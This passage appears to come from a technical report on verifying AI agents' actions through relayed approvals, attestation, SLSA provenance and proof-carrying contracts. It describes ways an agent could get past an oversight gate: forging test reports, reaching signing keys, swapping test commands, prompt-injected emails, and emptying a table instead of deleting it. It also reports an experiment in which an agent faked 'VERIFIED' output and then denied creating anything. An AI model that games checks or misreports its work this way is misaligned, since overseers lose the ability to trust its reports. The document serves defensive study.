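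An open mandate would suit Maria's 40 tables, but deletions lack some of the protections that purchases have. A merchant writes and signs the description of its own goods, whereas the harness has to check for itself what a table contains. Customers can also often get a refund for a wrong purchase, but a deleted table may be permanently lost.

### Approvals passed along a chain of agents

Maria may deal only with a main agent, which delegates the clean-up to a subagent. The subagent then asks to delete the table and states that Maria has approved it. This statement is a report of an approval, and its content may have changed between Maria and the subagent. Maria may have agreed to delete three tables, the main agent may have summarised them as "the old tables", and the subagent may have taken that to include a fourth.

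In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Under this guidance, a main agent should treat its subagents' output as information, not as instructions. So if a subagent reports that Maria approved something, the main agent should weigh the report as a claim. But the main agent has the role of a user or operator (a business that deploys the model) towards its subagents. If the main agent tells a subagent that Maria approved something, the subagent is therefore hearing it from a source whose instructions it normally follows, even though the main agent may have no authority over the table.

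The constitution also says that if a user's message contains unverified text supposedly from the operator, the model should be wary of giving that text more trust than it gives the user. The model can be less wary if following the text would make it more cautious. A gate could apply the same principle to relayed messages by acting on "Maria has withdrawn her approval" immediately, whoever passes it on, but requiring proof of "Maria has approved". A false withdrawal could delay the work, but that is usually easier to repair than a false approval.

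OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable system, in which each instruction has a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, puts the platform's rules at the top, followed by developers, users and default guidelines. Under this ordering, models ignore untrusted data by default, so an approval that arrived as untrusted data, perhaps in a tool result, would have no authority of its own. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may not always behave as intended.

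The gate can avoid depending on any agent's account of the approval if the agents pass along Maria's signed record unchanged. Each agent may add a signed restriction, but none may extend what Maria allowed. If $A_0$ is the set of actions that Maria approved and $A_k$ is the set that the $k$-th agent in the chain passed on, the gate allows only actions in

$$A_0 \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

If Maria approves the deletion of three tables and the main agent passes on her approval for only two, the subagent can delete only those two. If the main agent instead passes on approval for "all old tables", the subagent can still delete only the three Maria approved. AP2 could in principle support passing mandates from one shopping agent to another, but version 0.2 leaves this out of scope.

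## Remote attestation and signed provenance

A signed record is only as reliable as the machine that signed it. For the table deletion, the gate relies on an approval service and a backup service, and both may run on computers owned by a cloud provider or a contractor. If someone has replaced the backup-testing program with one that always reports success, the gate will receive a correctly signed "restore succeeded" record for a backup that nobody has restored.

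Remote attestation lets one party find out what software a distant machine has loaded. It relies on a signed statement from a part of the machine that this software can't change. Similarly, a signed provenance record identifies the process and inputs used to produce a file or report.

### One exchange, step by step

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) sets out the roles in attestation. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Suppose a contractor runs the test restores on its own server, and the gate must check whether that server has loaded the approved restore program.

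| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The contractor's server |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with what it should be | A checking service that the gate's operator trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The gate |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known good measurements | The developers of the restore program |
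| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The maker of the server's security chip |

An exchange could go as follows:

1. The gate gets a nonce from the verifier and sends it to the server. A nonce is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The server collects its measurements, which are hashes of the software it has loaded. It took them as it started up: each program hashed the next one before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the restore program.
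3. The restore program supplies the hash of its latest report. The security chip signs the measurements, the nonce and this hash together. Engineers call the signed statement a quote.
4. The server sends the report and the quote to the gate, which forwards them to the verifier. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it issued, that the measurements match the known good values, and that the report matches its hash.
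5. The verifier returns its result and the gate decides. The gate can add conditions of its own, for example that the report names last night's backup.

Without the nonce, the contractor could save a quote from a day when the approved program was running, replace the program, and send the old quote from then on. But the nonce proves only that the chip signed recently. The test restore may have happened much earlier, so the report must also give the time of the test.

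Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model because it resembles how an employer checks an applicant's claims. In their passport model, the server contacts the verifier itself and then presents the result to any gate that requires it. This avoids repeated checks, but the result may be out of date when the server reuses it, so it needs an expiry time.

One common security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, combines measurements in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. If a register holds the value $r_{i-1}$ and the machine is about to load component $c_i$, the new value is

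$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which the machine loaded them. A malicious program can add further measurements after its own, but it can't return the register to the value it would have had without that program.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, applied this design to the records that agents keep of their actions. Sokolov compares such a record to an aircraft crew's logbook, and attestation to the sealed flight recorder. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted a fresh quote from a machine in the expected state. It flagged a machine on which the measurement standing for the model had changed, detected an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote. The experiment simulated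 the chip in software, so it shows that the protocol works but not how well real hardware would resist an attacker.

### What a matching quote leaves open

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that a successful attestation shows the remote machine "was launched with the approved software state". The limit to launch matters because the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the attestation quote.

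*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing. Many providers now offer trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter from outside. A whole virtual machine can run in one, and the hardware can attest to it. But an administrator of Kubernetes, which commonly manages such machines, can still open a command line inside the virtual machine, and the measurements from its launch will still match. The EnclaveX system therefore gives secret keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation.

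An agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its software. If it reads a planted instruction on a web page, it may start doing what an attacker wants, even though the hashes of its code and model are unchanged.

An agent that could run commands on the contractor's server might be able to get a genuine quote for a report it wrote itself, because the chip signs whatever hash it receives. The gate can therefore rely on the report only if the restore program is the only program that can request quotes. For the same reason, Birkholz and colleagues require the part of a machine that produces evidence to be isolated from the part it describes.

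Attestation doesn't establish that the approved program works correctly, because a program with a bug has the expected hash on every machine. It also doesn't establish that the program's inputs were right, since the contractor could have given it last week's backup.

The quote also covers only what the deployment was set up to measure. Sokolov points out that not every deployment measures the model file, so a server could pass attestation while running a different model from the one its operator advertises. The chip maker's endorsement shows that a chip is genuine but doesn't identify its owner. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may want to admit only its own laptops to its network, rather than every healthy laptop of the same make. The gate should likewise require the key of the particular server it expects.

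Sokolov concludes that attestation moves trust rather than removing it. Anyone relying on the gate must now also trust the chip maker, the verifier and whoever supplies the reference values. Schambach and colleagues cite published attacks in which researchers broke trusted hardware. Even so, defeating a security chip is much harder than writing "restore succeeded", which is all an agent has to do when a gate accepts its assertions.

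### Attestation for AI agents

A company may say that its agent passes through a safety check before it replies or acts, but customers can't verify this because they can't see the company's servers. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a way to prove that the check runs for OpenClaw agents, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put a public wrapper program, which includes the check, into a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures the wrapper as it loads. The wrapper then loads the company's private agent, which stays secret because it isn't part of the measurement.

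For each request, the wrapper runs the agent, applies the check to the agent's output, and hashes the request together with the reply. The hardware signs this hash along with the wrapper's measurement. A customer can compute the expected measurement from the public source code and compare it with the signed one. Producing the signed statement took about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. Verification caught every simulated attack, including all 10 changes to the check's code and all 100 changes to replies.

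The check and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower inside the protected environment. The server also cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, though that was a rise from about 1 cent to 19 cents.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. One of the checks they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A dishonest company could also study the public check to find ways around it, or exploit a flaw in the wrapper to let its agent skip the check. In the experiments, the wrapper called the model through an outside service. The attestation covered how the wrapper made the call, but customers had to decide for themselves whether to trust the service.

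The same method could prove that an oversight gate ran before a tool call. This would be useful to a customer or an auditor, but it wouldn't improve the gate's evidence. If Cline ran in a trusted execution environment, the attestation could show that the harness had read the model's `requires_approval` flag, but the flag would still be the model's own judgement of its command.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that attests to the machine, its graphics processor (GPU), the model, the agent, and each input and output. Many of these measurements stay the same from one action to the next, so Omega stores and reuses them.

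| What Omega attests to | Time | When it needs a new measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | At first use |
| The model | 15.6 s | When the model changes |
| The agent | 1.6 s | When the agent changes |
| The input and output | about 0.2 s | For every request |

The first request would need almost 26 seconds of attestation and later ones about 0.2 seconds, if all the stored measurements remain valid. That delay seems acceptable for an action as serious as deleting a table. However, a stored measurement describes the model as it was when Omega measured it. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving according to its measurement and don't defend against later compromise.

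The researchers also used an automated prover to check that if a user accepts Omega's report, the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. In their tests, each turn of an agent's work took 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. The prototype didn't yet include the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the rest of Omega, but the researchers estimate that the barrier would add almost no time.

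Attestation can also cover what an agent does after it has started. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers, where an attacker can plant instructions in shared data files. A program outside the agent monitors its requests to the operating system and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier. The verifier compares this evidence with a list of the files, network addresses and tools that the agent's task allows, and can have the agent's job suspended or ended.

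When evidence arrived every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the test, typically in less than a second. The list of allowed behaviour alone caught 75% of attacks. Adding known patterns of malicious instructions raised this to 100%, but only for attacks that leave a recognisable pattern, so an unfamiliar attack could still get through. AEGIS acts only after it detects a violation. This can limit a slow theft of data, but a single request may be enough to lose a table, so AEGIS would supplement a gate rather than replace it.

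### What protected hardware costs a model

Attestation takes time, and running a model on a protected GPU also slows the model down. Estimates of this slowdown vary widely. On Nvidia's H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the model produced 4% to 8% less text per second. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found losses of 15.0% and 17.5% for two models on the same type of GPU. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.) On the newer H200, Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35% to 63%.

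Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, help explain the spread. On Nvidia's B200, they measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. The GPU's calculations hardly slowed down. The loss came from communication, because the hardware has to encrypt the commands and data that travel to the GPU and between GPUs. Sending one command took 3.5 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in protected mode.

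In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, protected mode lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the commands into one prepared sequence, each step took 2.5 milliseconds in normal mode and 2.6 in protected mode. Handling many requests at once also spreads the fixed overhead across them, and the H200 losses were smallest for large batches.

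Attesting the GPU adds time. In the test by Schambach and colleagues, the GPU signed a report that included a nonce, and the verifier compared the report's measurements with Nvidia's reference values. Together with attestation of the main processor, this took 1.16 seconds. Attestation would probably take longer in normal use, since the verifier ran on the same machine and skipped some checks that it couldn't yet perform on this hardware.

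An operator who only needs to prove which gate code ran can avoid most of this overhead. A gate made of ordinary code needs no GPU, so it can run in a trusted execution environment on the CPU while the model runs elsewhere at full speed. The attestation then doesn't identify the model that proposed the action, but a gate that relies on independent evidence doesn't need that information.

### Who signs a test report

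A provenance record describes how a file, such as a test report, was produced, and it matters a great deal who signs it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard that grades such records. Its build levels concern software builds, in which a platform turns source code into an installable program. The provenance record for a build lists who built the program, the process they used and the main inputs. The build platform can itself be compromised, as in the attack on the software company SolarWinds, where intruders inserted malicious behaviour during each build. SLSA can apply to any fixed piece of data, so its levels also suit test reports.

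Suppose that an agent submits a report that all 312 tests passed, with a provenance record attached.

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it takes to fake a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Writing a false record |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Changing what the platform signs, or stealing its key |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps its key away from the steps that users define | Exploiting a serious flaw in the platform |

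Level 1 helps against honest mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of the code. But the standard describes these records as trivial to forge, and the agent could write one itself. Signing the record with the agent's own key wouldn't help, because the signature would prove only that the agent had written it.

At level 2, the agent sends its code to a hosted service, which runs the tests and signs the record. If the agent edits the record afterwards, the signature will no longer match. But the tests are programs, and the agent may have written some of them. If the signing key is on the machine where they run, a test could read the key and sign a false record. Madatha describes the same weakness in a warning about local signing keys.

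According to SLSA, forging a level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one, and this deters people who could lose their job or face legal trouble. An agent faces neither risk, so level 2 probably offers less protection against a deceptive agent than against a dishonest employee. It should still stop an agent that is careless or too optimistic about its work.

Level 3 removes this route because user-defined steps can't reach the key. The agent would have to find a flaw that, under SLSA's definition, is beyond the abilities of most attackers. Even so, the record only shows how the report was produced. If the agent replaces the test command with one that prints "312 passed", the platform will run it and sign an accurate record of doing so. The gate therefore has to check that the record shows the right test command, the protected test files and the exact version that the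 agent wants to merge.

The signer's name can also be misleading. Some platforms let customers run the steps on their own machines. If such a machine generates the record, SLSA applies all its requirements to that machine, and the platform that coordinates the work is irrelevant. An agent with a command line on the machine could control the record of its own tests, even though the job went through a well-known platform.

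SLSA and remote attestation may eventually work together. SLSA was still developing its Build Environment track when it announced version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025). In this track, the platform checks the machine that runs a build against known good values at startup. A gate could then check both who signed the test report and what software the signer's machine had loaded.

### Repeating the work

A second party can also repeat the work and compare results. SLSA calls a build reproducible if the same inputs always give a bit-for-bit identical output, and verified reproducible if two or more independent platforms have confirmed this. For the test report, a second platform could run the same tests on the same version. The two reports would contain different times, but the gate could compare which tests passed. To get a false report accepted, the agent would have to get false results from both platforms.

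This works only if the platforms are really independent. SLSA gives the example of several platforms that all run the same software, with a flaw that an attacker can trigger by sending a build request. The attacker can then compromise all of them in the same way. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker compromises any one platform separately, and $c$ the chance that a shared flaw exposes all of them. The chance that all $n$ platforms give the same false result is then

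$$c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

If each platform has an independent failure probability $q$ of 1% and there is no shared flaw, using two platforms reduces the risk to 0.01%. If the probability $c$ of a shared flaw is 0.5%, the risk with two platforms is about 0.51%, and adding a third barely changes it. Three copies of one test service in the same company's cloud may therefore add little protection, as may three copies of one model acting as reviewers.

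Repetition also fails to catch errors in the inputs. If the agent weakened a test, every platform will produce the same undeserved pass. The gate can use repetition only when it can hold the inputs fixed, as with tests on one version of the code or a restore of one particular backup. If a second party repeats a check for a backup at 9:05, the result won't establish whether the backup existed at 9:00.

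Model outputs are especially hard to reproduce. Suppose a model on a remote server reviews and approves the deletion, and the gate's operator wants to confirm that this model gave that answer. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a second run may well produce different text. Sokolov explains that to reproduce the answer, the operator would need a record of the settings and the exact state of the random number generator when the answer began.

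Even then, the arithmetic can differ. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between machines or software versions. The differences are usually tiny, but when two words have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that word. Exact repetition therefore also requires the same numerical software and hardware behaviour.

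The operator could instead compare verdicts over many runs. If the genuine model refuses this request in 98% of runs, ten refusals in a row would make the reported approval look suspicious but couldn't disprove it, because the model sometimes approves the request. Attestation avoids this problem by tying a particular answer to the machine that produced it, even if nobody can reproduce the answer. A cryptographic proof of the computation could do this without relying on trusted hardware, but it requires much more computing power for large models.

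## Proof-carrying code and checkable proofs of computation

Attestation can show that a machine loaded an approved program, but nobody has approved a script that an agent has just written. No checker can decide every such script correctly, so a cautious gate passes the complicated ones to a person. The gate can accept some of these itself if the agent supplies a certificate, which is a proof that accompanies a program, action or result. The agent has to find the proof, but the gate can verify it with a small checker and without trusting the agent.

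### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this idea for operating systems. An application can run faster if some of its code runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but faulty code there can damage everything else on the machine. Under their method, called proof-carrying code, the application supplies a proof of safety along with the code:

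1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains a condition generator, the logical rules that a proof may use, and the facts that the receiver guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer runs the generator on the program. The generator works backwards from the last instruction and writes out a logical statement. If the statement is true, no run of the program can break the policy.
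3. The producer finds a proof of this statement and attaches it to the program.
4. The receiver runs the generator again on the program it received, so the producer can't substitute an easier statement.
5. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the policy's rules and the conclusion is the receiver's own statement.
6. The receiver runs the program as often as it likes, without further checks.

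Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C code. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proves that any program that passes the check reads only memory the policy permits. The recipient has to trust the checker and the policy, including the generator, but doesn't have to trust the producer, the producer's compiler or the software that found the proof.

### A loop that must stay inside a list

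Suppose that Maria has approved the deletion of 40 tables, and the harness has stored their identifiers in a list called `approved`, in positions 0 to 39. The agent submits this script:

```
i = 0
while i < 40:
    delete(approved[i])
    i = i + 1
```

The policy permits the script to delete `approved[k]` only if $0 \le k < 40$. Position 40 is past the end of the list, and in a low-level language a script that read it would treat whatever was stored there as a table identifier.

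A generator can't simply follow a loop round by round, because the number of rounds may depend on the data. The producer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a fact that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. For this script, $0 \le i$ is enough. The generator then writes:

$$(0 \le 0)\;\wedge\;\forall i:\,\big[(0 \le i \wedge i < 40) \Rightarrow (0 \le i < 40 \,\wedge\, 0 \le i+1)\big]$$

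The left part requires the invariant to hold at the start. The right part requires that in any later round, if the invariant holds and the loop continues, the deletion is permitted and the invariant holds again afterwards. The proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic and covers all 40 deletions.

Suppose the agent writes `i <= 40` by mistake. The statement would then require $i < 40$ to follow from $i \le 40$, which is false for $i = 40$, so no proof exists. The agent could claim a stronger invariant, $0 \le i < 40$, which would make each deletion look permitted. But it would also have to prove that the invariant still holds after each round, and the invariant fails when $i$ goes from 39 to 40. A false invariant therefore doesn't help the agent, even though the agent chooses it.

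The rules also have to match the machine's arithmetic. A 64-bit processor wraps around to 0 when a sum exceeds the largest number it can hold, so some facts about ordinary whole numbers are false for it. Necula and Lee therefore wrote their rules for 64-bit arithmetic. Wraparound doesn't matter with 40 tables, but a policy with the wrong arithmetic could accept an unsafe program with a valid proof.

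### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte working area, and write only to that area. It also banned backward jumps, which ruled out loops, and protected certain processor registers. They wrote four filters by hand and measured the checking time on a 175 MHz computer.

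| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Packets of two types between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the software needed no human help, thousands of times longer than checking it. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in the standard system, which interprets each filter and checks it as it runs. For the last filter in the table, this gain made up for the checking time after about 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of the recorded network traffic.

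Programs with loops were harder to certify. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine that computes a packet header's checksum. The program and its proof took up 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for ordinary programs.

Kernel extensions have since grown from packet filters into large programs, and kernels commonly analyse each one with a built-in verifier. Jia, Qin and colleagues found in *Rex* (2025) that these verifiers reject some safe extensions. With proof-carrying code, the producer of a safe program can keep looking for a proof, and the receiver doesn't need a more elaborate analyser.

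### Why the producer can be untrusted

A digital signature shows who sent a program, but the sender can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. The validity of a safety proof depends only on the program and the policy. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement that the proof must establish will usually change, and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also meets the policy.

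For the same reason, it doesn't matter how capable or deceptive the producer is. A more capable agent can find proofs that a weaker one would miss, but if the rules are sound, no one can prove a false statement from them. Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting faulty code past a test suite, but with a sound checker that chance stays at zero no matter how many attempts the producer makes.

These methods depend on the checker being sound, and real checkers have bugs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors in three existing proof checkers. One of them, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it mistook variable 10 for variable 8 and accepted a proof that a solvable problem had no solution. A capable producer could search for such errors, so it is even more important to keep the checker small.

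### Contracts that require a proof for every action

The packet filters were complete programs, but an agent usually chooses one action at a time and waits for the result. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) adapted the method to agents that work this way. The parties write a formal contract with constraints that must hold at all times. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, and each tool call must carry a proof that it respects the contract. The Airlock generates the statement to prove, checks the proof, and makes the call if the proof is correct.

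In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. If it has already committed €900, it can prove that another booking of €1,100 respects the budget, but not one of €1,200. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the booking is allowed because the hotel has no rating. It then reads an email with a planted instruction to send the passport elsewhere and tries to follow it, but this call fails too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack to block these calls.

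The agent often can't see everything that matters, and a tool may have several possible outcomes. The proof has to cover all of them. Let $C$ be the contract's constraint, $v$ what the agent can see, and $D(s,s')$ the tool's model, which says that the call may take the system from state $s$ to state $s'$. Leaving out the details of timing, the agent has to prove:

$$\forall s:\,\big(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \big(\exists s'\,D(s,s')\;\wedge\;\forall s'\,[D(s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')]\big)$$

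In words, for every state that respects the contract and looks the same to the agent, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must also respect the contract. Without the first requirement, the agent could "prove" that a call outside the model is safe because the model lists no outcomes for it.

The state may also change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock keeps running short control steps in the meantime, and the agent specifies how many of them its proof allows for. The proof must hold after any number of steps up to that limit, and it expires after that. This keeps the proof fresh by accounting for possible changes in advance, provided that the model includes them.

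Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the constraints then hold throughout the contract for any agent, including a malicious one. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as designed, and the agent has no other way to act. It also assumes that the tool models cover everything that can happen during a call, the records describe the world correctly, and the constraints are enough to give the protection the parties want. The researchers propose that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption before they sign.

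The team published code and checked its theorems in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It left practical questions, including whether agents can find the proofs in time and at an acceptable cost, to a future evaluation.

### Certificates for the answer "no"

Philipp's November study has measurements, though on a narrower problem. Many safety analyses use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. For example, an operator might ask whether any sequence of permitted requests would let an agent reach the production database. If the answer is yes, the solver can show such a sequence, but if the answer is no, the operator has nothing to inspect and has to trust a large and complicated program.

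A certificate can justify a "no" in small steps. Take two statements, $x$ and $y$, that may each be true or false, and four constraints:

1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

Suppose $x$ is false. Constraint 1 makes $y$ true, which violates constraint 2, so $x$ must be true. Constraint 3 then makes $y$ true, which violates constraint 4, so the problem has no solution. The certificate lists the constraints used at each step in order, and the checker only has to follow the list.

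Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write checkers for several kinds of solver and prove that if a checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the agents' code or proofs. The trusted base still contains the specifications, the core of the proof assistant Isabelle, several compilers and input readers, the front end of Verus (a tool that verifies Rust programs), and the software that stops agents from changing the specifications.

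In the main test, the checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries that Verus produced for 20 software packages. The packages were 17 small examples and the checkers themselves, so the test doesn't show how much of an ordinary program the checkers could handle. Certification took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for the original verification. But one unusually slow package accounts for most of the verification time. For the other 19, certification took about five times as long as verification.

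Philipp also tried to get false claims through the system. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the surrounding tools had six gaps. For example, the system blocked ordinary edits to a protected specification but not changes made with a shell command. One attacking agent changed an output function so that the program could print "VERIFIED" after rejecting a proof, and then reported that it had created nothing. A gate that checked only for the printed word would have accepted the false result. Philipp closed the gaps against the attacks in the test, but the protective tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could disable them.

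A correct proof can also be about the wrong problem. Sundance, another solver in the study, ignored commands that limit some constraints to part of a file and treated all the constraints as a single problem. It returned "no solution" with a valid proof, but the proof was for the misread problem. To prevent this failure of binding, the checker has to read the original problem itself, just as Necula and Lee's receiver generates its own safety statement.

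### Turning a policy into an equation

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes that agents attach to each action a cryptographic proof that it satisfies a formal policy. The first step is to translate the policy into polynomials, where a value of 0 means true and any positive value means false. "$a$ equals $b$" becomes $(a-b)^2$. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if they are all 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

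Say that an agent may refund only the exact amount $c$ of a charge, and only to the original card (code 1) or as store credit (code 2). For a refund of $a$ by method $r$, the policy becomes

$$(a-c)^2 + (r-1)^2(r-2)^2 = 0$$

For a charge of $49.99, a refund of 4,999 cents as store credit gives 0. A refund of 5,999 cents gives 1,000,000, so the agent can't certify it. But if the agent has looked up a different charge that is also for $49.99, the result is still 0.

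The policy can also require the intermediate steps of a calculation. In one of Gabbay's examples, each entry in a table of powers must point to the entry it was calculated from. A table containing only $2^2 = 4$ fails, although the equation is true, because the step from $2^1 = 2$ is missing.

The certificate proves that the action satisfies the policy for the given values. The trusted base includes the policy, its translation into polynomials, the source of the values and the cryptography. Gabbay proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the logic, but outlines the rest and leaves questions of specification, auditing and deployment to be resolved in a full implementation. The paper's contribution is therefore mathematical, and it gives no evidence about how well such certificates would work for agents.

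### Succinct proofs of computation

The cryptographic step uses a succinct proof, which is short and quick to check even if the computation was long. In outline, the prover runs the computation and writes every intermediate value into a table. Polynomial equations encode the rule that each entry must follow from earlier ones. The prover then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, which prevents later changes, and must answer questions about the polynomials at randomly chosen points.

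A few random points are enough because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero at only a few places. If its degree is $d$ and the verifier chooses among $p$ possible points, a false computation passes one check with probability at most

$$\frac{d}{p}$$

With a degree of one million and $10^{18}$ possible points, the chance is one in a trillion. A computer can make many attempts, so practical systems aim for a much smaller chance. Most of them use a hash function to choose the points, so the prover can produce the whole proof without interacting with the verifier. Some also hide the prover's private data from the verifier.

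A logical proof about a program covers all its possible runs. The proof for the 40-table script, for example, guarantees that no run will go past the end of the list. A succinct proof normally covers a single run. It could establish that a particular reviewing model, given this request, answered "approve", and the gate's operator could confirm that answer without repeating the run or trusting special hardware. The proof wouldn't show that the model was right to approve, or that it would approve the same request tomorrow.

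The main obstacle for large models is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. A model with 10 billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion additions and multiplications for each token, or piece of a word, it writes. A review of 500 tokens takes about 10 trillion operations, and the proof has to cover all of them. The overhead depends on the proof system and the hardware. If proving took 1,000 times as much work as running the model, a two-second review would take over half an hour to prove on the same machine. The proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the operator would usually have to convert the model's rounded decimals first, which can slightly change its answers.

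Proving that an action satisfies a short policy takes much less computation. The refund rule above, for example, needs only a few operations. But a gate with access to the amount and the refund method can evaluate the rule itself. A succinct proof is more useful when the gate isn't allowed to access the data, or when an outside auditor wants to confirm the gate's decision.

### Facts that enter without proof

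Suppose that the gate requires Maria's approval for table 7714 and a successful test restore within the past 24 hours. In symbols, the agent may delete table $t$ at time $T$ if

$$t \in \mathit{Approved}\;\wedge\;T - \mathit{Restore}(t) < 24\text{ hours}$$

At 9:05 the agent presents a proof: table 7714 is on the approved list, the last restore was at 3:00, and 6 hours and 5 minutes is less than 24 hours. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes the first two facts. If the agent supplied them, it could have invented both and the proof would still be valid. The harness therefore has to fill in the approved list and the restore time from independent evidence.

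The proof also stays valid if a clean-up job has removed the backup since the restore. Ciliberto and colleagues deal with this by specifying exactly what a record means. "The service reported a successful restore at 3:00" stays true because it describes a past event, while "A backup exists that can be restored" may stop being true at any moment. A contract that relies on the second claim also needs the backup service's promise to keep the backup.

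A proof adds very little for a single delete statement that names its table. The harness still has to check the backup and the approval, and it can compare the table's name and the times with a few lines of ordinary code. Proofs are more useful for a script that computes table names as it runs, or for a budget spread across many actions with uncertain fees.

Some conditions can't be stated formally, such as whether a hotel suits a family or whether an agent seriously considered less destructive options than deletion. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties agree in advance on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth for the purposes of the contract. In the travel example, the Airlock records the first rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. The proof then establishes that the expert gave the hotel a 7, but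 the expert can still be wrong, and a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating.

### Cheap proofs and the wrong policy

Until recently, the standard objection to proofs was that writing them by hand took too long for everyday software. AI has weakened this objection considerably. *SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes loop invariants and intermediate steps, and conventional software checks them. When a proof fails, the model receives the step that failed and can try to repair it. The system solved 95.2% of 475 tasks from earlier research and 91.5% of 1,000 tasks from a software verification competition, where the programs averaged 1,427 lines. CPAchecker, the leading conventional tool in that category, solved 60.1% of the competition tasks. *SCHWARZ* reports no incorrect verdicts among the answers its system accepted.

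So the need to write loop invariants by hand, which limited Necula and Lee's work, is now less of a barrier. But the results don't measure how well a model can decide what property to prove, because every task supplied it.

Better provers can make a flawed policy more dangerous. Suppose the policy forbids deleting any table without approval but doesn't mention emptying one. An agent that can't justify the deletion could instead remove every row and correctly prove that it deleted no table. If a weak prover failed to find this proof, the gate would block the action by accident, but a stronger prover could find it, and the gate would then let the agent erase the data.

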